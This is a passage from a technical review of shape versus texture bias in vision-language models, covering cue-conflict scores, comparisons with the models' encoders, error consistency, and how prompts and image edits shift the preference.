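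The treatment of unreadable answers can substantially change a model's score, as recent work on ordinary photographs shows. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs the full list of 1,000 ImageNet classes and asked them to choose one. The share of answers that were not on the list was 0.9% for InternVL3.5, 10.5% for Qwen3-VL and 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy was 43.4% when these answers counted as wrong, and 52.7% when an embedding model matched each of them to the closest class name.

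Such answers should be rarer with sixteen options, and Kisel and colleagues saw none in their tests with four. If they occur, a replication can use the same repair, but it should report the shape bias before and after. Matching vague text to the nearest class can favour one of the cues, as GPT-4V's captions show.

Kisel and colleagues also repeated their multiple-choice test with the options in different orders and reported confidence intervals. A cue-conflict test could do the same by shuffling the sixteen classes between runs. In the multiple-choice test, accuracy also depended on which wrong options were listed. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% with three random wrong options, 90.7% with three that were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% with the full list of classes. Cue accuracy from a list of sixteen is therefore not comparable with accuracy from a list of 1,000,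 and a VLM and its encoder should be compared using the same list.

Papers should also report how strictly they match answers to labels. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 VLMs on silhouettes and accepted only an exact match with the class name. It allowed no synonyms and capped answers at 100 tokens, partly to penalise refusals and long descriptions. These rules are easy to reproduce, but they score several kinds of failure the same way. A model that answers "plane" when the label is "airplane" gets the same score as one that answers "dog".

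Researchers also need to say how they combine the classes. Gavrikov and colleagues pool the answers from all sixteen classes. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies the same formula to each class separately and reports the median. Suppose a model gives 40 shape and 10 texture answers for one class, 30 and 20 for a second, and 5 and 45 for a third. The pooled shape bias is 75 ÷ 150, or 50%, but the median of the three class scores (80%, 60% and 10%) is 60%.

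### Models that reason before they answer

Many current VLMs can write out their reasoning before answering. Such models do not seem to have a published cue-conflict protocol, and the older rules for reading answers can fail on them. A model might write that the bottles would fit option F, that the outline is an elephant's, and that its answer is L. A program that takes the first letter it finds would record F, the texture answer. A second language model that lists every class mentioned would list both bottle and elephant.

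*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) used two prompts for a task of picking the odd one out of six shapes. One asked for only the answer in square brackets, and the other asked for reasoning followed by the answer in square brackets. In a shape-bias test, researchers can use this format to score the bracketed answer and ignore everything before it. They can also run both prompts on the same images to measure whether reasoning changes the shape bias.

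The reasoning prompt in that study would need to change for a cue-conflict test. It included an instruction to analyse the relations between the parts of each image, which would draw attention to shape, so the prompt would not be neutral. Asking the model to think step by step would avoid this.

A cap of 100 output tokens, as in *BareBones*, could stop a model before it finishes reasoning, and the missing answer would then look like a failure to recognise the image. A replication should set a generous limit and separately count any responses that are still cut off.

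The temperature result for LLaVA-NeXT 7B may not hold for reasoning models either. If r stands for one possible chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer is a sum over all such chains:

p(answer | image, question) = Σᵣ p(r | image, question) × p(answer | image, question, r)

A model could assign one answer letter a probability near 1 at the end of every chain of thought and still give different letters on different runs. If six chains in ten end with "elephant" and four with "bottle", a single run shows only one of the two. Running the model several times per image would show how stable the choice is, and averaging the results would give a more reliable score.

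The amount of reasoning is also a test condition. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under three settings each, apparently high, medium and low reasoning, and lists the "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL 8B separately. On the hardest images, those with 21 to 26 labels, GPT-5 scored 27.6% at the high setting and 31.3% at the low one. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL scored 20.1% and the Instruct version 27.6%. Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, found that accuracy on a counting task first rose with the number of reasoning tokens, to about 40%, and then fell. Neither study measured shape bias, but their results are a reason to report a separate score for each reasoning setting, along with the average number of tokens the model used.

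## Whether vision-language models favour shape more than their encoders

In the multiple-choice test by Gavrikov and colleagues, 18 of 19 VLMs chose the shape more often than the texture. All 19 had a far higher shape bias than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 (22.3%), and most had a slightly higher one than CLIP ViT-L/14 (about 60%). But the VLMs' shape bias was lower than that of their own encoders about as often as it was higher.

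The full results are below, ordered by shape bias in the multiple-choice test. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. A dash marks the four models that did not follow the multiple-choice instructions.

| Model | Shape bias, multiple choice | Cue accuracy, multiple choice | Shape bias, captions | Cue accuracy, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.25% | 67.7% | 80.67% |
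| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.33% | 73.2% | 75.58% |
| InstructBLIP Flan-T5-XL | 68.2% | 79.58% | 67.1% | 81.50% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 64.8% | 82.92% | 67.9% | 65.50% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.33% | 63.2% | 68.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 64.1% | 80.25% | 62.7% | 75.58% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 63.4% | 80.42% | 62.3% | 73.25% |
| MoE-LLaVA-Qwen | 62.9% | 59.50% | 63.2% | 75.33% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.50% | 69.7% | 68.50% |
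| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 61.7% | 68.08% | 63.0% | 71.83% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.4% | 80.75% | 61.4% | 76.08% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.2+ | 61.1% | 90.83% | 61.3% | 82.42% |
| MoE-LLaVA-Phi2 | 59.6% | 82.33% | 61.1% | 75.42% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.58% | 64.0% | 65.08% |
| MoE-LLaVA-StableLM | 59.1% | 80.08% | 63.0% | 73.92% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 57.2% | 83.42% | 63.5% | 65.25% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 73.83% | 66.2% | 57.50% |
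| Emu2-Chat | 52.9% | 75.08% | 59.6% | 65.00% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.75% | 53.6% | 52.67% |
| CogAgent | – | – | 67.4% | 60.33% |
| CogVLM | – | – | 57.6% | 66.58% |
| UForm-Gen | – | – | 38.8% | 64.50% |
| Qwen-VL Chat | – | – | 38.2% | 67.42% |

### Against ResNet-50 and against CLIP

GPT-4V has the lowest multiple-choice score, 47.9%, but that is still more than twice ResNet-50's score. The other models score between 52.9% and 73.8%. ResNet-50 is an old network, but its preference for texture is still typical of standard CNNs. *Position*, a 2026 paper on texture bias, again finds that these networks favour texture over global shape when the two conflict.

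Most of this gap comes from the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 13B scores about 42 points higher than ResNet-50, while its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, scores 59.8%, which is already about 37 points higher than ResNet-50.

The comparison with CLIP ViT-L/14 is closer. In multiple choice, 12 of the 19 VLMs score higher than it does, and in captions 18 of 23 do. Gavrikov and colleagues call this interesting because so many of their VLMs use CLIP ViT-L/14 as an encoder. But several of the 12 do not use it. InternVL-Chat 1.1 has its own 6-billion-parameter vision encoder, and the two InstructBLIP models use one from EVA-CLIP. These three have the highest scores in multiple choice. The developers of Gemini and the larger Qwen-VL models disclosed few details about them. The 68.3% score for InternVL-Chat 1.1 could simply mean that its encoder has a stronger shape bias than CLIP.

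### Eleven models and their own encoders

For eleven of the VLMs, Gavrikov and colleagues could test the encoder separately, using zero-shot classification on the same 1,200 images. The table gives each VLM's score minus its encoder's score, in percentage points. For the published differences, they gave the encoder bare class names, such as "elephant", as text. The column for 80 templates shows the differences recalculated from the published scores with a differently worded baseline, explained below. The last column gives error consistency, which measures how closely the VLM and its encoder agree image by image.

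| VLM | Encoder | Shape bias, bare names | Shape bias, 80 templates | Cue accuracy, bare names | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | EVA-01-CLIP | +7.4 | +7.8 | −14.42 | 0.787 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | CLIP | +4.2 | +2.6 | −3.50 | 0.735 |
| MoE-LLaVA-Qwen | CLIP | +3.0 | +1.4 | −24.25 | 0.514 |
| InstructBLIP Flan-T5-XL | EVA-01-CLIP | +1.8 | +2.2 | −6.83 | 0.737 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | CLIP | +1.5 | −0.1 | −3.00 | 0.768 |
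| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | CLIP | −0.2 | −2.3 | −1.08 | 0.675 |
| MoE-LLaVA-Phi2 | CLIP | −0.3 | −1.9 | −1.42 | 0.734 |
| MoE-LLaVA-StableLM | CLIP | −0.8 | −2.4 | −3.67 | 0.731 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | CLIP | −2.7 | −4.3 | −0.33 | 0.709 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | CLIP | −3.9 | −5.5 | −9.92 | 0.671 |
| Emu2-Chat | EVA-02-CLIP | −9.5 | −12.7 | −11.08 | 0.610 |

With bare names, five VLMs have a higher shape bias than their encoders and six have a lower one. The average difference is less than a tenth of a point. Four of the differences are statistically significant at the 5% level: the rises for InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5 13B, and the falls for LLaVA-NeXT 34B and Emu2-Chat.

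The largest rise and the largest fall are unlikely to be noise, but the other two significant results, differences of 4.2 and 3.9 points, are less certain. If the scores of a VLM and its encoder were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.2 points, and both results would fall just short of significance. A test that pairs the two answers to each image can detect smaller differences, because it removes the variation caused by some images being harder than others. With eleven tests, though, one borderline result could easily arise by chance.

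Cue accuracy fell in all eleven pairs, which makes the rises in shape bias look less impressive, since lost texture answers alone can raise the ratio. These are the approximate counts for the four significant pairs:

| VLM | Shape answers, encoder | Shape answers, VLM | Texture answers, encoder | Texture answers, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 691 | 640 | 349 | 227 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 601 | 617 | 404 | 346 |
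| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 601 | 496 | 404 | 390 |
| Emu2-Chat | 646 | 477 | 388 | 424 |

InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, which has the highest shape bias in the multiple-choice test, gave the shape answer for about 50 fewer images than its encoder. Its shape bias rose because its texture answers fell by even more. Of the eleven VLMs, only LLaVA-1.5 13B gave more shape answers than its encoder, by 16 images out of 1,200. Only Emu2-Chat clearly shifted from one cue to the other, giving fewer shape answers and more texture answers than its encoder.

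The eight VLMs that share the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder range in shape bias from 56.0% to 64.1%, so the encoder alone does not determine a VLM's shape bias. VLMs with more shape-biased encoders also do not always have a stronger shape bias themselves. Of the three encoders, InstructBLIP's has the strongest shape bias (66.4%), and the two InstructBLIP models have the strongest of the eleven VLMs. Emu2-Chat's encoder is second at 62.5%, but Emu2-Chat has the weakest shape bias of the eleven.

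These comparisons are not perfectly matched. LLaVA-NeXT splits an image into sections to process it at a higher resolution, whereas the zero-shot test gives CLIP the whole image once. All three LLaVA-NeXT models have a lower shape bias than CLIP, and splitting the image may contribute to this, although the study did not test that. The comparisons also assume that the encoder inside the VLM has the same weights as the published one. According to the first version of the study, the developers kept all these encoders frozen.

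### The wording of the baseline

The wording of the class names also affects an encoder's zero-shot score. Besides using a single template, Radford and colleagues combined many templates. With 80 of them, the text encoder produces 80 vectors for "elephant", one for each sentence, and their average represents the class:

class vector = (1/80) Σₖ text vector of template k

Gavrikov and colleagues scored each encoder with bare names, with one template and with all 80:

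| Encoder | Bare names | One template | 80 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 59.8% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| EVA-01-CLIP g/14 | 66.4% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| EVA-02-CLIP E/14+ | 62.5% | 64.4% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the wording does not significantly change shape bias. The change for CLIP is only 1.7 points, but the differences between the VLMs and their encoders are also small. When CLIP with 80 templates is the baseline, LLaVA-1.5 13B's advantage shrinks from 4.2 to 2.6 points, and the 7B model's disappears. Four VLMs then have a higher shape bias than their encoder and seven have a lower one, with an average difference of −1.4 points. LLaVA-1.5 13B also loses its small lead in the number of shape answers, because CLIP with 80 templates names the shape in about 641 images.

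The researchers argue that bare names are the fairer baseline because the multiple-choice prompt also lists bare names. This is reasonable, but the 80 templates raise CLIP's cue accuracy from 83.75% to 86.83%, so they may better show what the encoder can do. Since both baselines are defensible, a gain that appears under only one of them is weak evidence that adding a language model increases shape bias.

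Changing the VLM's task matters more than changing the templates. When captions replace multiple choice, ten of the eleven VLMs score higher than their encoders do with bare names, and only Emu2-Chat stays below. LLaVA-NeXT 34B goes from 3.9 points below CLIP to 6.4 points above it. But this comparison changes the task as well as the model, because a caption can describe anything, while zero-shot classification is limited to sixteen classes, as is the multiple-choice test. The results show that VLMs often favour shape more than their encoders when they describe an image freely, though part of the difference may come from how the researchers matched captions to classes.

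### How the claim changed between versions

In the March 2024 version of the study, then titled *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) wrote that VLMs are "often more shape-biased than their vision encoders". But when they compared VLMs with their own encoders, the VLM was more shape-biased in five pairs and less in six. The statement fits the caption results, or the comparison that uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as a common reference, better than it fits these eleven pairs.

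In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Gavrikov and colleagues are more careful. They say that VLMs inherit their encoders' bias to some extent and describe VLMs as more shape-biased than "pure vision models". If that phrase means classifiers such as ResNet-50, the second claim is well supported. The abstract still goes beyond the data. It contrasts the VLMs' tendency to recognise objects by shape with what a plain vision encoder would do, but all three encoders in the matched comparison prefer shape when tested alone.

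The 2024 version's table of differences also attaches some values to the wrong models. It lists a rise of 4.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 1.5 points for the 13B model, but the individual scores in the same version (61.4% for 7B and 64.1% for 13B) show that these are swapped. It also lists a fall of 3.9 points for LLaVA-NeXT 7B that belongs to the 34B model. The ICLR version corrects both errors.

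### Agreement on individual images

Two observers can have the same shape bias and still choose the shape in different images. To check for this, Gavrikov and colleagues used error consistency, which measures whether two observers make errors on the same images more often than chance would predict. Only an answer that names the shape class counts as correct, so errors include both texture answers and answers that match neither shape nor texture.

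The measure is Cohen's kappa. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shape accuracies of the two observers. If their errors were unrelated, both would be correct on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂):

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. A negative value means that the two agree less often than expected by chance.

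The highest value in the matched comparison is 0.787, for InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B and its encoder. The VLM named the shape in 53.3% of the images and the encoder in 57.6%, so:

expected agreement = 0.533 × 0.576 + 0.467 × 0.424 ≈ 0.505

observed agreement = 0.505 + 0.787 × (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.89

The two therefore agreed on about 89% of the images and disagreed on about 11%, or roughly 125. Gavrikov and colleagues report kappa as 78.7% and conclude that this leaves at least 20% room for decisions that differ from the encoder's. But kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two achieve, and here chance alone would produce agreement on about half the images. The 20% figure mistakenly treats kappa as the share of images on which the two agree.

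Their broader conclusion, that the VLM does not simply pass on its encoder's answers, still holds. Error consistency cannot detect some of the differences between the two, because it treats a texture answer the same as an answer that matches neither cue. InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B matched neither cue in 333 images, while its encoder did so in only 160. The VLM must therefore have given a different answer from its encoder in at least 173 images, or 14%.

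This also explains why the pair with the largest rise in shape bias has the highest error consistency. Much of that rise came from the VLM replacing texture answers with other wrong answers, and both count as errors.

LLaVA-NeXT 7B, by contrast, has almost the same shape bias as CLIP, but its error consistency with CLIP is only 0.675. This corresponds to disagreement on about 16% of the images, or nearly 200, where one model named the shape and the other did not. A VLM can therefore have the same shape bias as its encoder but choose the shape in different images.

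Some disagreement would arise even without a language model. Switching CLIP from bare names to 80 templates raises its cue accuracy by 3.1 points, so CLIP's answer must change in at least 37 of the 1,200 images. The kappa values would be easier to interpret with a reference value, such as the error consistency between two runs of the same encoder with different templates. Evidence from the model's output probabilities and training stages is also needed to infer from these differences where in the model the choice between cues takes place.

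Gavrikov and colleagues also compared VLMs with each other and with the ten people from the original experiment. The VLMs tended to make errors on the same images, even when they used different language models. Their errors also resembled people's more than the errors of ImageNet-trained classifiers did.

### What shapes the encoder's own preference

Since the encoder accounts for most of the distance from ResNet-50, its own preference needs an explanation. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so language is an obvious candidate. But OpenAI also trained versions of CLIP with a ResNet as the image encoder, and Gavrikov and colleagues found that these prefer texture about as strongly as ordinary ResNets do. (ViT stands for vision transformer, the patch-based kind of network used in most VLMs.)

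| Network | Training | Shape bias | Cue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 22.3% | 67.33% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 20.8% | 71.83% |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 25.4% | 70.83% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet labels | 28.6% | 65.83% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels, with pretraining on ImageNet-21k | 45.4% | 63.67% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | CLIP | 59.8% | 83.75% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | CLIP, then ImageNet labels | 32.1% | 82.75% |
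| EVA-01-CLIP g/14 | Image-text pairs | 66.4% | 86.67% |
| EVA-02-CLIP E/14+ | Image-text pairs | 62.5% | 86.17% |
| EVA-02-CLIP 8B | Image-text pairs | 56.6% | 88.33% |

Training with language is therefore not enough to make an encoder prefer shape. The type of network may also matter, since the ViT trained without text scores well above every ResNet in the table, including those trained with CLIP's method. But these networks also differ in size and training data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of design. Larger encoders do not always have a higher shape bias either. EVA-02-CLIP 8B, with 8 billion parameters, scores lower than E/14+, with 5 billion.

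The two rows for ViT-L/14 are the most informative because both models start from the same trained network. Further training on ImageNet labels lowered the network's shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%, as shape answers fell from 601 to 319 and texture answers rose from 404 to 674. Cue accuracy barely changed, so the network could evidently still use both cues, but it now preferred texture. The drop of almost 28 points is about three times the largest difference between any of the eleven VLMs and its encoder.

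The change could come partly from how the researchers read out the answers. The fine-tuned network uses a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, whereas the original compares its image vector with text vectors. Either way, a network that started with CLIP's shape bias ended up with a texture bias after training on labelled photographs.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested whether language can push an image classifier in the other direction. They trained classifiers on ordinary labelled images and added a language model whose weights stayed fixed. Their explicit method turns a written description of each class into a vector. During training, an extra loss rewards the classifier if its image vectors are similar to one another in the same pattern as the descriptions:

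total loss = classification loss + λ · alignment loss

alignment loss = (1/N²) · ‖Sᵥ − Sₗ‖²

For a batch of N images, Sᵥ contains the similarity between every pair of image vectors, and Sₗ contains the similarity between the descriptions of their classes. λ sets the weight of the alignment in the loss. For example, if the descriptions of "cat" and "dog" are more alike than those of "cat" and "truck", the loss pushes the vectors of cat and dog images closer together. The trained classifier runs without the language model.

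Their implicit method places a frozen block from a language model between the vision encoder and the classifier, without adding a loss term. A trainable layer on each side of the block matches the vector sizes. Image information therefore passes through language-model layers, as in a VLM, but the output is still a label from a fixed list.

Gowda and colleagues tested both methods on their own conflict images, which combine the shape of one TinyImageNet class with the texture of another. The standard classifiers mostly followed texture, and both methods shifted them markedly towards shape. Gowda and colleagues suggest that language encourages more abstract and global representations. They don't give a shape-bias percentage, and they used a different set of images, so their result can't be compared directly with the VLM scores.

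The shift may have other causes. Explicit guidance also raised ordinary accuracy on TinyImageNet from 58.7% to 65.6%, so those classifiers may have become better at recognising objects in general. The implicit method adds layers that the baseline lacks, which makes it harder to attribute the change to language. The finding still suggests that language can change a vision network's preference during training, even without a prompt. This does not happen with every method, since CLIP's ResNet-50 was trained on image-text pairs and kept the usual preference for texture.

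### Language-model size and human feedback

The scores give no consistent evidence that a larger language model makes better use of the shape information in the encoder's vectors. The cleanest comparisons are between versions of the same VLM with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters in the language model. In the multiple-choice test, shape bias was 2.7 points higher in the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 and 1.7 points higher in that of LLaVA-RLHF, but 2.0 points lower in that of LLaVA-NeXT. All three differences are within the uncertainty of the scores.

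The larger steps are harder to interpret because other things also changed. InternVL-Chat fell from 68.3% to 61.1% between versions 1.1 and 1.2+, as its language model grew from 13 to 34 billion parameters. But version 1.2+ also used a different family of language model and ten times as much instruction-training data. LLaVA-NeXT 34B also has a different language model from the smaller versions.

Gavrikov and colleagues did find some sign that size affects shape bias in captions, once they excluded captions that named no class. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 62.8% to 65.1% with the larger language model, and LLaVA-NeXT scored 66.9% at 7B and 73.6% at 34B. However, InternVL-Chat still fell sharply with size, from 74.5% to 62.3%, and LLaVA-NeXT fell slightly between 7B and 13B. Each score also covers a different subset of the images, so the pattern is weak evidence.

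Developers also train some VLMs with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of answers serve as the training signal. Since people strongly prefer shape, this training could in principle pass on their preference. LLaVA-RLHF allows a fairly direct test because it is a version of LLaVA-1.5 with such training added:

| Size | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
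| 7B | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| 13B | 64.1% | 63.4% |

The differences between models trained with and without human feedback are negligible. This is not very surprising, since people who judge answers about ordinary photographs seldom have to choose between shape and texture. GPT-4V had the lowest multiple-choice score, but this is weak evidence about the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI did not publish a version without this training and it is unclear whether the training included images. Two models from one family and one outlier are too few to rule out an effect, but they show that human feedback doesn't guarantee a human-like preference for shape.

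### Models released since 2024

A search in October 2026 found no cue-conflict scores for VLMs released in 2025 or 2026. Recent work does examine shape and texture in VLMs. For example, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, use the distinction to study why these models fail on corrupted images, which is a different question from which cue a model follows when shape and texture point to different classes. The VLM percentages in this section therefore describe models more than two years old and may not hold for current ones.

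For models such as Qwen3-VL, whose encoder changed during training, a new matched comparison would have to test the published SigLIP-2 encoder and the retrained one separately. Zero-shot classification may no longer work properly for the retrained encoder, because its image vectors may no longer match SigLIP-2's text vectors. Training a new classifier on the retrained encoder's output would avoid that problem but could introduce another bias towards shape or texture, as the fine-tuned CLIP suggests.

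## How far a prompt can move the preference

In the eleven matched pairs, the VLM's shape bias differed from its encoder's by less than 10 points, but rewording the question can shift it further. Gavrikov and colleagues varied the question about the same 1,200 images and moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between about 49% and 72% without retraining the model. The model scored 68.3% with the neutral question, so prompts shifted its answers much further toward texture than toward shape.

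### Asking for the shape or the texture

The simplest biased prompts replace only the question in the multiple-choice test. One version is "Identify the primary shape in the image.", and the other has "texture" instead of "shape". The sixteen options and the request for a single letter stay the same. The researchers gave both versions to InternVL-Chat 1.1 and 1.2+, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, Qwen-VL Max and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision.

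The shape prompt often gave about the same shape bias as the neutral question, while the texture prompt changed it more. Neither prompt lowered cue accuracy much. Accuracy ranged from 80.3% to 90.8% across the five models and three questions, and from 82.3% to 90.8% for the neutral question alone.

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that the models use shape by default but still have access to some texture information, which a prompt can bring out. The list of options may also contribute. All sixteen options are names of objects, so picking "the primary shape" from them is likely to mean naming the main object, which is already the task in the neutral question. The texture prompt sets a new task, but it fits the options poorly, since an airplane or a clock is not a texture. The model has to infer that it should name the object that the surface pattern comes from.

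The researchers compared InternVL-Chat 1.1 with version 1.2+, which has a larger language model, and found no evidence that the larger model was easier to steer, although it might be expected to understand such a request better. As with the neutral scores, other differences between the two versions make this comparison hard to interpret.

### Synonyms for shape and texture

A model might react to the word "texture" without connecting it to anything in the image. To check this, Gavrikov and colleagues put synonyms from Thesaurus.com into the same sentence, one at a time. They used twelve synonyms for shape, including "outline", "contour" and "silhouette", and sixteen for texture, including "surface", "fabric" and "smoothness". They tested these on InternVL-Chat 1.1 and LLaVA-NeXT 7B.

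Synonyms of "shape" and "texture" could steer the models to some extent, which suggests that the effect does not depend on one particular word. The scores for the texture synonyms were more scattered. The researchers deliberately kept every synonym, including several for texture that make no sense for a picture, such as "taste" (in "Identify the primary taste in the image"), "feeling" and "balance". The shape synonyms are closer to one another in meaning, although "format" and "model" are poor substitutes too. "Pattern" appears on both lists and tended to act like a texture word.

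The scatter is useful evidence because a model that switched to texture after any unusual question would score about the same with "taste" as with "surface". The shape synonyms are less informative because the shape prompt itself often gives nearly the neutral score, so a synonym that works like "shape" would give about the same result as one that has no effect. A cleaner experiment would add words unrelated to shape or texture, such as "price" or "owner", and measure how far they move the score. Rewording the neutral question changed LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias by at most one point, but none of those versions contained an odd or irrelevant word.

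### Letting a language model write the question

The hand-written prompts may not have been very good, so Gavrikov and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, search for better wording. Mixtral had no access to the images, only to text and the scores that its prompts achieved.

The search began with an instruction to Mixtral. The version for reducing shape bias described a picture of an elephant with dog fur and gave "dog" as the right answer. The instruction also defined accuracy and shape bias and asked for a short, creative prompt, with each proposal on its own line after the word "PROMPT". The researchers wrote the first exchange, so the conversation started with the neutral question and its score.

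From then on, a program extracted each of Mixtral's proposals, added the sixteen options and prompted the VLM with the resulting question for the cue-conflict images. It then sent the cue accuracy and shape bias back to Mixtral with a request for another attempt. During the search, the VLM always chose its most probable token, so that random variation in its answers would not distort the feedback to Mixtral.

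One conversation about LLaVA-NeXT 7B started from a shape bias of 59.43% and a cue accuracy of 82.58%. Mixtral's first proposal was "Based on the surface characteristics and patterns, which category does the image most resemble?" With this question, shape bias fell to 50.9% and cue accuracy to 78.25%. The two percentages can be turned back into approximate counts:

| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Neutral question | Mixtral's first proposal | Change |
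|---|---|---|---|
| Shape answers | 589 | 478 | −111 |
| Texture answers | 402 | 461 | +59 |
| Neither | 209 | 261 | +52 |

With the new question, the model gave 111 fewer shape answers but only 59 more texture answers, so 52 more answers matched neither cue. If texture answers had stayed at 402, shape bias would still have fallen to 478 ÷ (478 + 402), or 54.3%, so the loss of shape answers alone could account for more than half of the 8.5-point drop. This was only the first step of one search, and Gavrikov and colleagues report that cue accuracy stayed similar or improved for most of the prompts they found, though it fell severely for some outliers.

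Getting Mixtral to search well took some trial and error. It declined offers of a tip for better prompts. When the instruction included an example of a shape-biased or texture-biased answer, the example often turned up in Mixtral's proposals. When the instruction didn't ask for creativity, Mixtral sometimes wrote long prompts that differed only in their synonyms. It also tended to stop early, and it ended the conversation about LLaVA-NeXT 7B by declaring the current prompt the best one. In some conversations, it raised shape bias after the researchers had asked for a decrease. A more persistent search might have found stronger prompts, so the results are a lower bound on how far prompts can move the preference.

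For both LLaVA-NeXT 7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best searched prompts produced a stronger texture bias than the hand-written ones, but only roughly matched them in steering toward shape. Mixtral's wording may have worked better because it stated the task more explicitly, which was to name the category that the image resembles in its surface. "Bottle" is a possible answer to that question but an odd reply to a request for the primary texture.

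On InternVL-Chat 1.1, the difference between the two extremes was 23.3 points. If cue accuracy stayed at the neutral 89.33%, the answers would divide roughly as follows:

| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most texture-biased prompt | 49% | 525 | 547 |
| Neutral question | 68.3% | 732 | 340 |
| Most shape-biased prompt | 72% | 772 | 300 |

The wording changed the balance by about 250 answers, or a fifth of the images. The texture prompt removed 28% of the model's shape answers, while the shape prompt removed only 12% of its texture answers. Some of the remaining 300 texture answers probably come from images like the bear behind the clock texture, where the animal's shape is barely visible.

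### What a held-out test would need

The scores given to Mixtral were computed on the same images as the final result. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge this and present the search as a proof of concept, meant to show that such prompts exist. They do not claim that the prompts would work equally well on other images or models.

The best of many prompts is likely to look better than it is, because some of its advantage comes from luck with these particular images. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The standard error of InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias is about 1.4 points. If the search had tried 50 prompts with exactly the same true effect, and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high:

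expected excess of the best prompt ≈ 2.25 × 1.4 ≈ 3 points

This probably overstates the problem, since all the prompts were tested on the same images and their errors are partly shared. Luck therefore cannot explain a fall of 19 points towards texture. It could explain much of the rise from 68.3% to 72%, but the hand-written shape prompt had roughly the same effect without any search, which is some evidence for a small real increase.

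A proper held-out test has to split the source photographs rather than the 1,200 images made from them. The images reuse 160 object photographs and 48 textures, so a random split would put the same elephant skin in both halves, and a prompt that happened to suit it would score higher on both. A researcher could, for example, reserve five of the ten objects and one of the three textures in each class for the final test. These 80 objects and 16 textures allow 1,280 combinations. Removing the 80 in which the object and texture belong to the same class leaves 1,200 conflict images, as many as in the existing test.

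Geirhos and colleagues made only a sixth of the possible pairs, so most of these combinations do not exist yet, but style transfer could produce them. The prompt search would use only images made from the other photographs, and the researcher would choose one prompt to favor shape and one to favor texture before looking at the test images. Running the same two prompts on other VLMs would then show whether their effect is specific to one model.

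### Shuffled patches and added noise

A user can also change the answer by editing the picture. Gavrikov and colleagues tried two edits, one that damages shape and one that damages texture.

For the first, they cut each image into equal squares and shuffled them. The images are 224 pixels wide, so squares of 112 pixels give 4 pieces, squares of 56 give 16 and squares of 28 give 64. A cat cut into 64 pieces no longer has an outline, but most pieces still show some of its elephant skin. Textures made of many objects, such as bottles, probably suffer more because the cuts can split the objects.

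The second edit adds random noise to every pixel. If x is the brightness of one colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1, the new value is:

x′ = min(1, max(0, x + ε)), where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1. At a variance of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.71, which is most of the scale. Nearly half of mid-grey values end up at 0 or 1. Fine texture depends on small differences between neighbouring pixels, and noise of this size overwhelms them. An outline extends across much of the picture, so a model can combine evidence from many pixels, which partly cancels the random errors. Averaging 196 pixels, for example, shrinks these errors by a factor of about 14.

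Both edits moved shape bias much further than any prompt:

| Model | Shuffled, 28-pixel squares | Neutral question, original image | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 8.4% | 59.2% | 89.5% (variance 0.5) |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 6.1% | 68.3% | 91.7% (variance 0.3) |

CLIP, tested alone with zero-shot classification, showed similar trends to LLaVA-NeXT 7B, though LLaVA-NeXT reached the highest shape bias. The edits also lowered cue accuracy substantially, to 48.6% in the worst case, still far above the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

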